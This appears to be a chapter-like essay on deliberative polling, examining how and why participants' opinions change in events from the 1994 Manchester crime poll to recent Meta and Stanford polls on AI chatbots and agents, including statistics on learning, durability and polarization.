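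### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* that interviewers questioned 869 people from a random sample of British voters and invited them to the event. The organisers offered £50, a weekend in a good hotel, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question politicians. Of those invited, 301 came. They spent five and a half hours in 20 small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning MPs from the three main parties.

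Participants answered 52 questions before and after deliberating. Forty-nine were about policy, and three were about debatable matters of fact, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of the 52. If nothing had really changed, two or three would have shown a significant change by chance.

| Opinion, from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour) | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer |
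|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
| Stiffer sentences | 4.18 | 3.79 | 53% |
| Right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Police on duty should carry guns | 2.67 | 2.36 | 51% |
| Firmer discipline in schools | 4.28 | 4.44 | 42% |
| Death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |

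Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights. They also put more faith in parents and schools to prevent crime, and less in policing. But support for stiffer sentences remained well above the middle of the scale, and large majorities still wanted the death penalty and harsher prisons.

Luskin and colleagues had the impression that many participants learned how expensive prison is and heard arguments that it may not work. Opinion moved in the same direction as in Gilens's American experiment on prison spending, not in the direction associated with general political knowledge in that study.

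The participants learned about the subject. Correct answers to four true-or-false questions about the legal system rose from 53 to 71 per cent. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and the share who knew it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community put together rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Their general knowledge of British politics did not improve over the weekend.

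### Changes that cancel, and changes that look small

The average answer on the death penalty hardly moved, yet only 58 per cent of participants gave the same answer twice. Among the other 42 per cent, moves towards and away from the death penalty cancelled out. About half of this group only became either more sure or less sure of the side they were already on. Eight per cent of all participants switched sides.

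Gross change of this kind is weak evidence that people learned something. Someone who has hardly thought about a question may answer it differently a month later for no particular reason, an instability that the political scientist Philip Converse made famous in the 1960s. The Manchester poll had no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their answers without the event. Net change is better evidence because random changes tend to cancel out.

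The net changes look small on a five-point scale, but Luskin and colleagues argue that a one-point change in an average would be close to unattainable. A person who starts at 3 can move by two points at most. Many people already hold the opinion they would hold after learning more, so they stay where they are. Others move by a single point, and some move against the trend. If a share $a$ of the group moves in the prevailing direction by an average of $s$ points, and a share $b$ moves the other way by an average of $t$, the group's average changes by

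$$as-bt$$

On the question of stiffer sentences, 53 per cent of participants changed their answer. If each of them had moved by exactly one point, about 46 per cent would have become more lenient and 7 per cent more severe, which would produce the observed fall of 0.39 points in the average answer. For the average to fall by a full point, all 53 per cent would have had to become more lenient by nearly two points each.

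Support for sending more offenders to prison fell by 0.49 points, the largest change on any of the five-point scales. The average change, ignoring direction, was about 0.2 points. The scales run from 1 to 5, so the average change was about 5 per cent of the four-point range and the largest was about 12 per cent.

### The range across polls

Manchester was fairly typical of the polls that followed. In Fishkin and Luskin's summary, well over half of all policy questions showed a significant net change. Factual knowledge commonly rose by around 10 percentage points, and occasionally by far more. In a 1999 Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic, the share of participants who understood how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16 to 73 per cent.

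Voting intentions moved further than most policy opinions. Support for the Australian republic rose by 16 points. Just before the British general election of 1997, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 points among participants, and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20. Bartels's calculations for American presidential elections produced much smaller shifts in votes. One possible reason is that a weekend of discussion gives a third party far more attention than it normally gets. (Fishkin and Luskin helped to run these polls, as the organisers did for most of the results below.)

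They name one exception, a Danish poll in 2000 on joining the euro, where voting intentions did not change appreciably. According to *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a page from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, support for the euro rose from 45 to 56 per cent and opposition from 37 to 43 per cent. Both sides grew because nearly all the undecided made up their minds. Among people with an opinion, support rose only from 55 to 57 per cent. The Danes had already voted in six referendums on European matters, so most of them probably knew the arguments.

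Opinions on familiar questions also changed least in Manchester. Only a third of participants changed their answer about whether teaching children right from wrong reduces crime, the lowest figure for any question. But opinions about prison changed a good deal, even though most people had surely thought about prison before.

The share of significant changes is a poor guide to their size, because a larger sample can detect smaller changes. A 2021 American poll on climate and energy had 962 participants and a comparison group of 661. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports significant changes on 66 of its 72 questions, or 92 per cent, against 67 per cent in Manchester. But the climate poll had three times as many people as Manchester's, so it could detect changes a little over half as large. Participants' opinions changed significantly relative to the comparison group on 22 of the 27 questions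 that divided the parties most sharply. In an earlier American poll, America in One Room (2019), the parties' averages moved closer together on 20 of 26 such proposals, according to *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre on democracy.

The climate poll took place online, as many now do. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 online deliberations with at least 100 participants up to December 2025, in places including Taiwan, Tunisia, Nepal and Brazil. These deliberations used a Stanford video platform that manages the queue of speakers, limits how long each can talk and prompts those who have been silent. In a Finnish trial, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.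 A trial in Nepal, with sound but no video, had mostly similar results.

### Polls about AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, with separate groups in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,545 participants and a comparison group of 1,108.

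Some of the changes look large. In Spain, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 38 to 54 per cent. Opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose by 11 to 16 points in every country. Participants in Germany, Spain and the United States improved on all five knowledge questions, and those in Brazil improved on four.

The effects of deliberation look smaller when participants are compared with people who did not deliberate. Participants were asked about 36 proposals. Their opinions changed significantly more than the comparison group's on 7 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States, while chance alone would produce about two in each country. Among American participants, support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by almost one point on a scale from 0 to 10. It also fell by nearly 0.4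 among Americans who had not deliberated, so the effect of deliberation was about 0.6 points.

Subtracting a second group's change also adds sampling error, so some real effects probably went undetected. The largest effects detected were 0.6 to 1.1 points, or 6 to 11 per cent of the scale, similar to the largest changes in Manchester. The event was shorter as well. According to Gelauff and colleagues' records, people assigned to its small groups spent about two hours in them on average, although the schedule allowed nearly four.

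Part of the change came from people who had no opinion at first. In Germany, agreement that chatbots used for information should give predictable answers rose from 63 to 75 per cent. "Don't know" answers fell from 14 to 3 per cent, and disagreement hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that most of the new supporters had been undecided, as in the Danish poll, and few people changed sides.

An October 2024 poll in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. It had about 900 participants and a comparison group of about 1,000. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and users to actively choose what an agent remembers. In several countries, participants also became considerably more positive about AI. They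 understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still found technical ideas such as hallucination (an AI system producing false or nonsensical output) difficult.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a poll that Stanford organised with companies including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical or financial uses. They were more open to those uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

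A month earlier, another poll covered a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the Colorado group gives only a rough idea of what informed Coloradans would think.

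### Do opinions move in the same direction?

*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) looked for a common direction of opinion change across deliberative polls. Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist values. The strongest shifts were on statements about how the world works rather than what governments should do. But the sample of questions was small, and leaving out those on which opinions had not changed makes any pattern look stronger than it is.

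The Manchester results only partly fit the pattern. Participants became more concerned about suspects' rights, which sounds liberal, but they also put more weight on firm school discipline and the family, which sound conservative. In the climate poll, nearly all the changes were towards doing more about climate change, but Democrats also became more willing to build nuclear power stations.

The AI polls show that the direction of change can depend heavily on who is deliberating. During the same weekend, Spaniards became more supportive of making chatbots humanlike and Germans became less so. In 2023, agreement that AI chatbots will make people feel less lonely rose in Germany, Spain and the United States but barely changed in Brazil. A nearly identical statement about AI lost support in the five countries polled in 2024. But in every AI poll that reported conclusions, participants ended up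 wanting openness and user control, and in 2023 opposition to the secret use of past conversations grew in all four countries. These results give reason to expect support for consent in another AI poll, but not to expect people to become either more or less comfortable with humanlike machines.

### Who declines to attend

These results represent an informed public only if the people who attend are like those who don't. In Manchester, about a third of those interviewed attended. They differed significantly from the others on 14 of 102 measures, compared with about five expected by chance, and most of the differences were small. The clearest difference was in knowledge. On five of the eight factual questions, participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer. Across polls, Fishkin and Luskin find that those who attend are usually a little older, better educated and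 more interested in the subject.

Luskin and colleagues point out that people who already know more have less to learn, so the poll may understate the effect of information. This is plausible, but people also differ in ways that surveys rarely measure. Someone willing to spend a weekend discussing crime with strangers may be more open to changing her mind than a neighbour who knows just as little and stays at home. The poll could then overstate the effect information would have on the whole public.

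Low attendance is a more serious problem in the newer polls. For the 2023 chatbot poll, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels that anyone can volunteer to join. A third of them were interested in taking part, and 39 per cent of those invited turned up. At those rates, about 13 per cent of those interviewed would attend if all were invited. Around 60 per cent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, which seems high for a technology less than a year old.

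The comparison group for this poll had also expressed interest in taking part, so that interest can't explain why the two groups changed differently. But the participants had gone on to attend, and in Germany they already differed significantly from the comparison group on 13 of the 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues consider these differences small because both groups were on the same side of each question.

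### What lasts

In the Danish poll, at least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once during the event, so an answer at the end of a weekend may not be a settled opinion. Organisers can check by asking again later. A 2023 American poll on voting rules, America in One Room: Democratic Reform, had more than 500 participants. They and a comparison group answered the same questions again about three months afterwards. The table gives some of the results from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, as percentages of all participants.

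| Opinion | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to people with felony convictions on release | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75 | 92 | 85 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57 | 64 | 64 |
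| Make each state's chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 |

About half of the change lasted on the first four questions, where opinions had shifted the most, and all of it lasted on the last two. Some of the reversal on the first four may be a statistical effect, because the largest changes in any survey are the most likely to be partly due to chance. Participants had also gone back to their usual news and company in the meantime.

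The table probably makes changes of opinion look more durable than they are. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports only changes in policy opinions that were still significant relative to the comparison group after three months, so the table leaves out changes that had faded by then. It does show that some effects of a single event can last for months. Participants' gain in confidence lasted particularly well. The share who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65 to 75 per cent, and was still 74 per cent three months later.

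Some effects may take time to appear. The Manchester participants' general political knowledge did not improve over the weekend, but it had improved by the time interviewers returned about ten months later. The participants may have started to follow politics more closely.

The 2021 climate poll included a follow-up a year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were 10 per cent more likely than the comparison group to want the Democrats to control Congress. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23 per cent less likely to want this. Deliberation did not similarly strengthen the link between people's votes and their concern about crime, which the poll had not covered.

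*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* concludes that participants became better at voting in line with their priorities. This may be right, but people rated the importance of climate a year after deliberating, and the event could have changed those ratings. The participants who still thought climate unimportant had heard the case for action and rejected it, while many people in the comparison group may never have considered that case. The two groups might therefore have voted differently even if deliberation had not affected how anyone turned priorities into votes.

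## Is it the information that changes minds in a deliberative poll?

A deliberative poll does more than inform people. Luskin and colleagues describe the Manchester poll as a single large treatment that ran from the invitation to the last questionnaire. It included the weeks of anticipation, the briefing, the discussions and even the talk in the corridors and bars. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home can show that the whole treatment changed opinions, but not which part of it did.

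Participants' final answers are some guide to the public's informed preferences if they changed their minds because they learned facts or heard good arguments, but a much poorer guide if they were following their group or pleasing the organisers.

### Did the people who knew most change most?

Luskin and colleagues combined most of the Manchester policy questions into five indices, each running from 0 to 1. For each index they fitted the equation

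$$P_2-P_1=a+b\,I_2+c\,(P_1-G_1)$$

- $P_1$ and $P_2$ are a participant's positions before and after the event.
- $I_2$ is the share of seven factual questions she answered correctly at the end.
- $G_1$ is the average starting position of the other people in her small group.

If learning drove the changes, people who knew more at the end should have moved further in the direction of the sample's average change, so $b$ should have the same sign as that change. If people conformed to their groups, $c$ should be negative, because someone who started above her group's average would move down towards it.

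| Policy index | Average change (% of scale) | Difference between all seven right and none right (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter, more certain punishment | −5.9 | −7.5 |
| More power and resources for the police | −6.2 | −10.0 |
| Weaker legal protection for suspects | −3.9 | −7.7 |
| More self-protection by citizens | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| Tackling social causes of crime | +4.8 | −0.7 |

On four of the five indices, participants who answered everything correctly moved about 7 to 10 per cent of the scale further than those who answered nothing correctly. On the fifth, social causes, opinion shifted about as much as on the others, but final knowledge made no difference. When discussing that subject, participants told one another about well-off people who commit crimes and poor people who don't, and stressed the family's role in teaching values. A quiz about courts and Parliament would not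 measure the effect of such conversations.

Group pressure looks strong at first, because $c$ is large and negative on every index. But $P_1$ appears on both sides of the equation. Anyone who happens to give an unusually high answer the first time will probably give a lower one the second time, whatever her group thinks. When Luskin and colleagues separated her own starting position from the group's, the group's average had a statistically significant effect on only two indices. Moving someone from the group with the lowest starting average to the one with the highest would have shifted her by about 4 per cent of the scale. (*Deliberative Distortions?*, which covers 21 deliberative polls, also found no strong or routine tendency for groups to converge or polarize.)

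Luskin and colleagues took a high final score as the sign that someone had learned a lot, rather than the more obvious measure, the improvement in her score ($I_2-I_1$). They reasoned that the people who learned most might show the smallest gains. Someone who gets all seven questions right at the start can't improve her score, but she may still learn a great deal, because seven questions cover a tiny part of what there is to know. Psychologists have also found that people who already know a subject tend to absorb new information about it more easily.

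This may be true, but the regression doesn't prove it. Luskin and colleagues report in a footnote that starting knowledge predicts opinion change essentially as well as final knowledge does. So the people who changed most tended to be those who knew most before the event, and they may also have been more attentive or more willing to reconsider. The regression compares different people, as statistical imputation does. Education is an unlikely explanation, since it didn't predict change on any index. Causation could also run the other way, if people who had turned against prison found it easier to remember facts that supported their new view.

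The regression is compatible with learning having caused most of the shift in views on punishment or about an eighth of it, depending on what the final score represents. The average participant moved by 5.9 per cent of the scale and ended with 61.7 per cent of the answers right. If the whole final score reflects learning during the poll, learning accounts for 0.617 × 7.5, or 4.6 of the 5.9 points. But the average score had risen by only 9.7 percentage points. If the coefficient measures the effect of each extra correct answer, the measured gain accounts for 0.097 × 7.5, or 0.7 points.

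### Changing the order of two topics

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that avoids comparing knowledgeable people with ignorant ones. In March 2002, 133 residents of the city and its surrounding towns spent a weekend considering whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax they collect from new businesses. Half of the 16 small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax-sharing first. Everyone answered the same survey questions at recruitment, after the first topic and at the end.

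By the midpoint, both halves of the sample had accepted the invitation, received the briefing on both topics and spent a morning in moderated discussion. The only planned difference between them was the topic they had discussed.

| Change | Revenue-sharing first | Airport first |
|---|---|---|
| Towards revenue-sharing, by halfway | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Correct answers on revenue-sharing, by halfway | +40 points | +6 points |
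| Towards revenue-sharing, from halfway to the end | +0.090 | +0.318 |
| Away from airport expansion, by halfway | +0.085 | +0.168 |
| Correct answers on the airport, by halfway | +9 points | +16 points |

The opinion scales run from −1 to 1. On revenue-sharing, the top of the scale means strong support for voluntary agreements or state incentives to share, and strong opposition to each town keeping control of all its revenue. The groups that discussed this first moved from −0.153 to +0.160, from leaning towards local control to leaning towards sharing. The others didn't move until they discussed it in the afternoon, and then they moved by almost the same amount. (One sentence in the working-paper version swaps the labels of the two groups, but the paper's table has them right.)

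This is much better evidence than the Manchester regression that discussing a subject changes opinions about it. It also shows that anticipation, a briefing document and a morning of civil conversation about something else were not enough to change opinions on revenue-sharing. Discussion had less effect on the choice between voluntary and compulsory sharing. By the halfway point, people who had discussed the subject had moved 0.085 towards voluntary sharing and the others had moved 0.039, a difference that could easily be chance.

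The on-site discussion added little to the change in views on the airport. Both halves of the sample had become less supportive of expansion by the halfway point, and the gap between them was not statistically significant. Neither half moved noticeably afterwards. Farrar and colleagues suggest that most of this smaller change happened before the weekend, through reading and conversations at home. But the sample was so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of discussion.

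They think the airport differed because people already knew about it. In the year before, the region's main newspaper had published 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue-sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, answering 39 per cent of questions correctly against 25 per cent for revenue-sharing. The explanation fits the Danish poll on the euro, where people had heard the arguments for years. But the two topics differ in many ways, and the quiz had only two questions specific to each.

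Learning and opinion change went together in these results, since participants learned the most about revenue-sharing and also changed their opinions on it the most. But randomizing the order can't separate the effect of the facts from the effects of arguments and other participants' reactions, because people heard all of these together in each session's small-group discussions and questions to a panel.

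### A poll that five explanations could not account for

In May 2009, Europolis brought together 348 citizens from across the European Union near Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change for three days. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) gives their average answers at four points in time, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Opinion | At recruitment | On arrival | At the end | Two months later |
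|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
| Climate action before economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 |

On all four measures, more than half of the change between recruitment and the end of the event happened before the discussions began. This resembles the airport result and suggests that anticipation and the briefing can matter a good deal. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding from Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury, in which attitudes changed most before the deliberation began. Some of the early movement in Europolis may have had nothing to do with the event, because a European election campaign was under way. Interviewers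 did not question the comparison group at the two middle points, but by the end of the study that group had also become more willing to put climate action first, by 0.24 points compared with the participants' 0.45.

Sanders then tested five explanations of why participants changed more than the comparison group:

- **Self-selection.** He reweighted participants to resemble the comparison group in sex, education and political interest. The effects hardly changed, though reweighting can't correct for an unrecorded trait such as open-mindedness.
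- **Knowledge.** He measured each participant's improvement on a six-question quiz.
- **Quality of discussion.** He averaged the ratings that members of each small group gave their own discussions.
- **Group pressure.** He measured how far each person started from the group's average.
- **Arguments.** He used people's ratings of how far the documents, experts, politicians and informal conversations had clarified their thinking.

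For the last four, he looked for links with eight opinions, four on immigration and climate change and four on the European Union. By his count, only 4 of 72 effects were statistically significant, one of them in the opposite direction to the one he expected, and chance alone would produce three or four. Knowledge was no better a predictor when he used the final score, as Luskin and colleagues had done, instead of improvement. It then predicted only one opinion, the importance of immigration, and the relationship was negative.

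The null result in Europolis fails to repeat the Manchester result, but it doesn't show that learning had no effect. Six questions give a noisy measure of learning, and people may not know which speaker changed their minds. Sanders also measured opinions two months after the event, when other influences had had time to act. And learning may move people in different directions. If it makes those who favour immigration more favourable and those who oppose it more opposed, as John Zaller's work would suggest, a model that estimates one common effect will find nothing. By contrast, *Change for the better*, which tested several claims about how deliberation changes opinions in three policy areas, found "substantial, though qualified" support for them.

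People can also change their minds in ways that no factual quiz would detect. In Manchester, experts who defended suspects' rights asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused. Someone who had never imagined this might change her mind without learning any new fact. She might also notice that two of her opinions conflict. *A different take on the deliberative poll* (Sturgis, Roberts and Allum, 2005) uses five British deliberative polls to study how deliberation affects the consistency between a person's attitudes, which it calls "constraint". Greater consistency would be an ambiguous sign of reflection, because people can also learn from politicians which opinions usually go together.

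### Reading without discussing

If reading and private thought could do the same work, there would be little need to bring people together. Goodin has argued that conversation is useful mainly because it starts people thinking, and that the thinking is what counts. Minozzi and colleagues tested this with 402 constituents of two US senators, who considered immigration policy in one of three ways:

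1. In the discussion condition, 198 people joined moderated online text chats in groups of two to nine, for 45 minutes to an hour.
2. In the reflection condition, 102 people worked alone through the same videos, policy options and drawbacks, on screens that made them wait before moving on.
3. In the control condition, 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

Compared with the control condition, solitary reflection raised scores on a six-question quiz by 7 percentage points and discussion raised them by 4, but the gap between the two was well within chance. Discussion raised people's own ratings of whether they had learned something, gained clarity, come to respect the other side or revised their views by 9 per cent of the scale, compared with 5 per cent for reflection. People also enjoyed discussion more.

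Talking therefore seems to have an effect that reading does not, even when people learn no more facts from it. But the questions about change were subjective and combined several things. The experiment did not measure which way policy opinions moved, so we can't tell whether people who reflected alone ended up with different views from those who talked. The groups may also have differed despite the random assignment, because people in the discussion condition had to turn up at a fixed time. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the data to correct for the differences they could measure.

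Reading can pass on what other people learned by deliberating. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of voters spends four or five days studying a ballot proposal and writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) pooled 13 experiments from Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents, in which some voters read such a statement. They scored beliefs about the proposal from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right). Readers averaged 0.55, compared with 0.21 for people who had seen only the ordinary official guide or nothing.

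The gains did not clearly depend on sex, age or education. They were smaller for some ethnic minorities. Ársælsson and Gastil describe this difference as slight, but in their coefficients the effect on Black and Hispanic respondents is only about 60 per cent of the effect on white respondents. Neither lower faith in deliberation nor differences in prior knowledge explained the gap. A briefing that leaves some groups less informed than others would reproduce, on a smaller scale, the uneven knowledge that distorts ordinary surveys. In Manchester, social characteristics hardly predicted whose opinions changed, but the sample was too small to say much about minorities.

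Ársælsson and Gastil cite earlier research on the same statements, which found that people with less accurate beliefs improved more after reading one. Luskin and colleagues assumed instead that knowledgeable people learn most. Both can be right if well-informed people had little room to improve on the questions asked, but then neither study shows who learned more.

### Who chooses the facts and the experts

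Even if information does change people's minds, somebody has to select it. *The Independent* newspaper drafted the Manchester briefing, which covered the main proposals political leaders were discussing. A booklet like this can be fair to every party and still omit an option that none of them supports. The choice of facts can matter too. Manchester participants improved most on two facts, Britain's large prison population and its many life sentences, and both suggest that the country already punished severely. Facts about how often released burglars reoffend might have moved opinion differently.

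Eight regional polls on electricity supply, held mostly in Texas between 1996 and 1998, are Luskin and colleagues' best evidence that the particular speakers matter little. The participants differed, the expert panels overlapped only in part, and the panellists' answers varied considerably, but the broad results were the same in all eight. A few charismatic experts are therefore unlikely to have produced them. The similarity can't rule out an influence common to all the polls, since electricity companies sponsored all of them and the same researchers studied the results.

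Sanders suspects this kind of influence in Europolis. Liberal-minded academics and their collaborators usually organise deliberative polls, and he thinks their outlook may affect participants even when the organisers try to be neutral. His main clue is that Europolis participants became more favourable to the European Union, which was not one of the poll's two topics. But three friendly days with people from other member states could explain this equally well. An earlier EU-wide deliberative poll, on Turkey's possible membership, produced no such shift. Manchester participants came to favour firmer school discipline, which is hard to attribute to liberal organisers.

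The New Haven experiment counts against a general wish to please, since people who had not yet discussed revenue-sharing did not move towards it. It can't rule out a slant in the revenue-sharing material, because everyone eventually received the same material. To test for a slant, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to different briefings, experts or styles of presentation. Sanders proposes such an experiment on the style and outlook of the event. Farrar and colleagues point out that fewer participants would then experience the best version of the event, so the poll would estimate informed opinion less precisely.

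## Do people agree more or less as they learn more?

Average opinion can change a lot without changing how much people disagree. If everyone raises their rating of a policy by one point out of ten, the average rises by one point, but the gap between any two people stays the same. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, so for his proposal these gaps matter more than the average.

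Researchers measure these distances between the averages of two groups, such as parties, within a single discussion group, or across a whole population. The results can conflict. A standard measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two parties of equal size whose averages are $D$ points apart,

$$\text{variance of the whole public}=W+\frac{D^2}{4}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within the parties. If the parties' averages converge, only the second term shrinks. The total can still rise if party members come to disagree more among themselves. Other gaps can also open, as in Althaus's abortion example, where full information lowered women's support by 12 points more than men's.

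### Democrats and Republicans in one room

The most detailed evidence on party differences comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 523 registered voters who completed the poll and a control group of 844 who answered the same questions at home. Each participant stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout. Participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

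Fishkin and colleagues picked out 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. By the researchers' count, the parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed.

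| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
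| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The 20 include the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring even though the gap between them did not shrink significantly. Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three quarters of it remained. It shrank by a third on immigration but by less than a tenth on the environment. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, which had divided them less.

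On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, though sometimes only slightly. The gap usually shrank because one party moved much further than the other. Republicans moved more on immigration, where their support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats moved more on expensive economic proposals. The scale accounts for some of this, because a party that starts near one end has little room to move further in that direction.

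The public can remain divided even when the parties move closer together. If the standard deviation within each party were a constant 3 points, narrowing the gap between the parties from 3.9 to 3.0 would reduce the variance of the whole public from 12.8 to about 11.3, or by 12 per cent. Most disagreement would still be between members of the same party.

### A year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed both groups through the 2020 election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average fell from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend but was back up to 4.05 by July 2020. The weekend appears to have had no lasting effect on this score relative to the control group.

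The combined score understates the changes on individual issues because they partly cancelled out, but these changes faded too. On immigration, participants moved 1.17 points to the left during the weekend and had moved most of the way back ten months later. On the economy, they moved 0.53 points to the right and then almost completely back. Liberals and conservatives who had moved towards each other largely moved apart again, and their warmer feelings about the other party also faded. This doesn't trouble Fishkin and colleagues, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. The fading is more of a problem for anyone who wants to know what views people would settle on.

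In October 2020, participants preferred voting for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more and became more confident in their own opinions.

That explanation probably accounts for only part of the difference. Before the event, participants were already more liberal and better educated than the control group, and somewhat less likely to be Republicans. Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the weekend's changes in policy opinion raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points. The weekend may have affected votes in other ways, but the 24-point difference between the two leads is a poor estimate of its effect.

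### Inside the discussion groups

Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups of like-minded people become more extreme as they talk, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and want to fit in. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for effects of this kind in 372 small groups from 21 deliberative polls. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The paper tests for three changes:

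- Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinion within the group.
- Polarization, in this literature, is a move by the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 has polarized, even if its members agree more than before.
- Domination is a move by the group's average towards the starting opinion of its men, or its better-educated or richer members.

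Group members' opinions became more alike in 59.5 per cent of cases, but the standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013, on a scale where it can be as high as 0.5. Groups polarized in 45.4 per cent of cases, so they moderated slightly more often. They moved towards the views of their advantaged members a little less than half the time. The average individual's opinion still changed by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale, so these results weren't due to people clinging to their views.

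These results are strong evidence against routine group pressure in deliberative polls, where organisers discourage shows of hands and nobody has to agree. They may not apply to other discussions, such as those of a jury, whose members have to converge on a verdict. A 2023 review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers on a broader range of deliberative events found that about half reported more polarization and half less.

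### Who changes places

A public can become more united without anyone changing sides, or stay as divided as before while many people swap. In a study from January 2026, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure this swapping, which they call opinion mixing. They use a statistic called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of participants. If the more favourable member of a pair is still the more favourable one after deliberation, the pair has kept its order. Then

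$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that keep their order}-\text{pairs that reverse}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8. If each moves halfway to the average, they end at 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The spread has halved, but tau is 1 because their order hasn't changed. If they end at 6, 4 and 8 instead, two of the three pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

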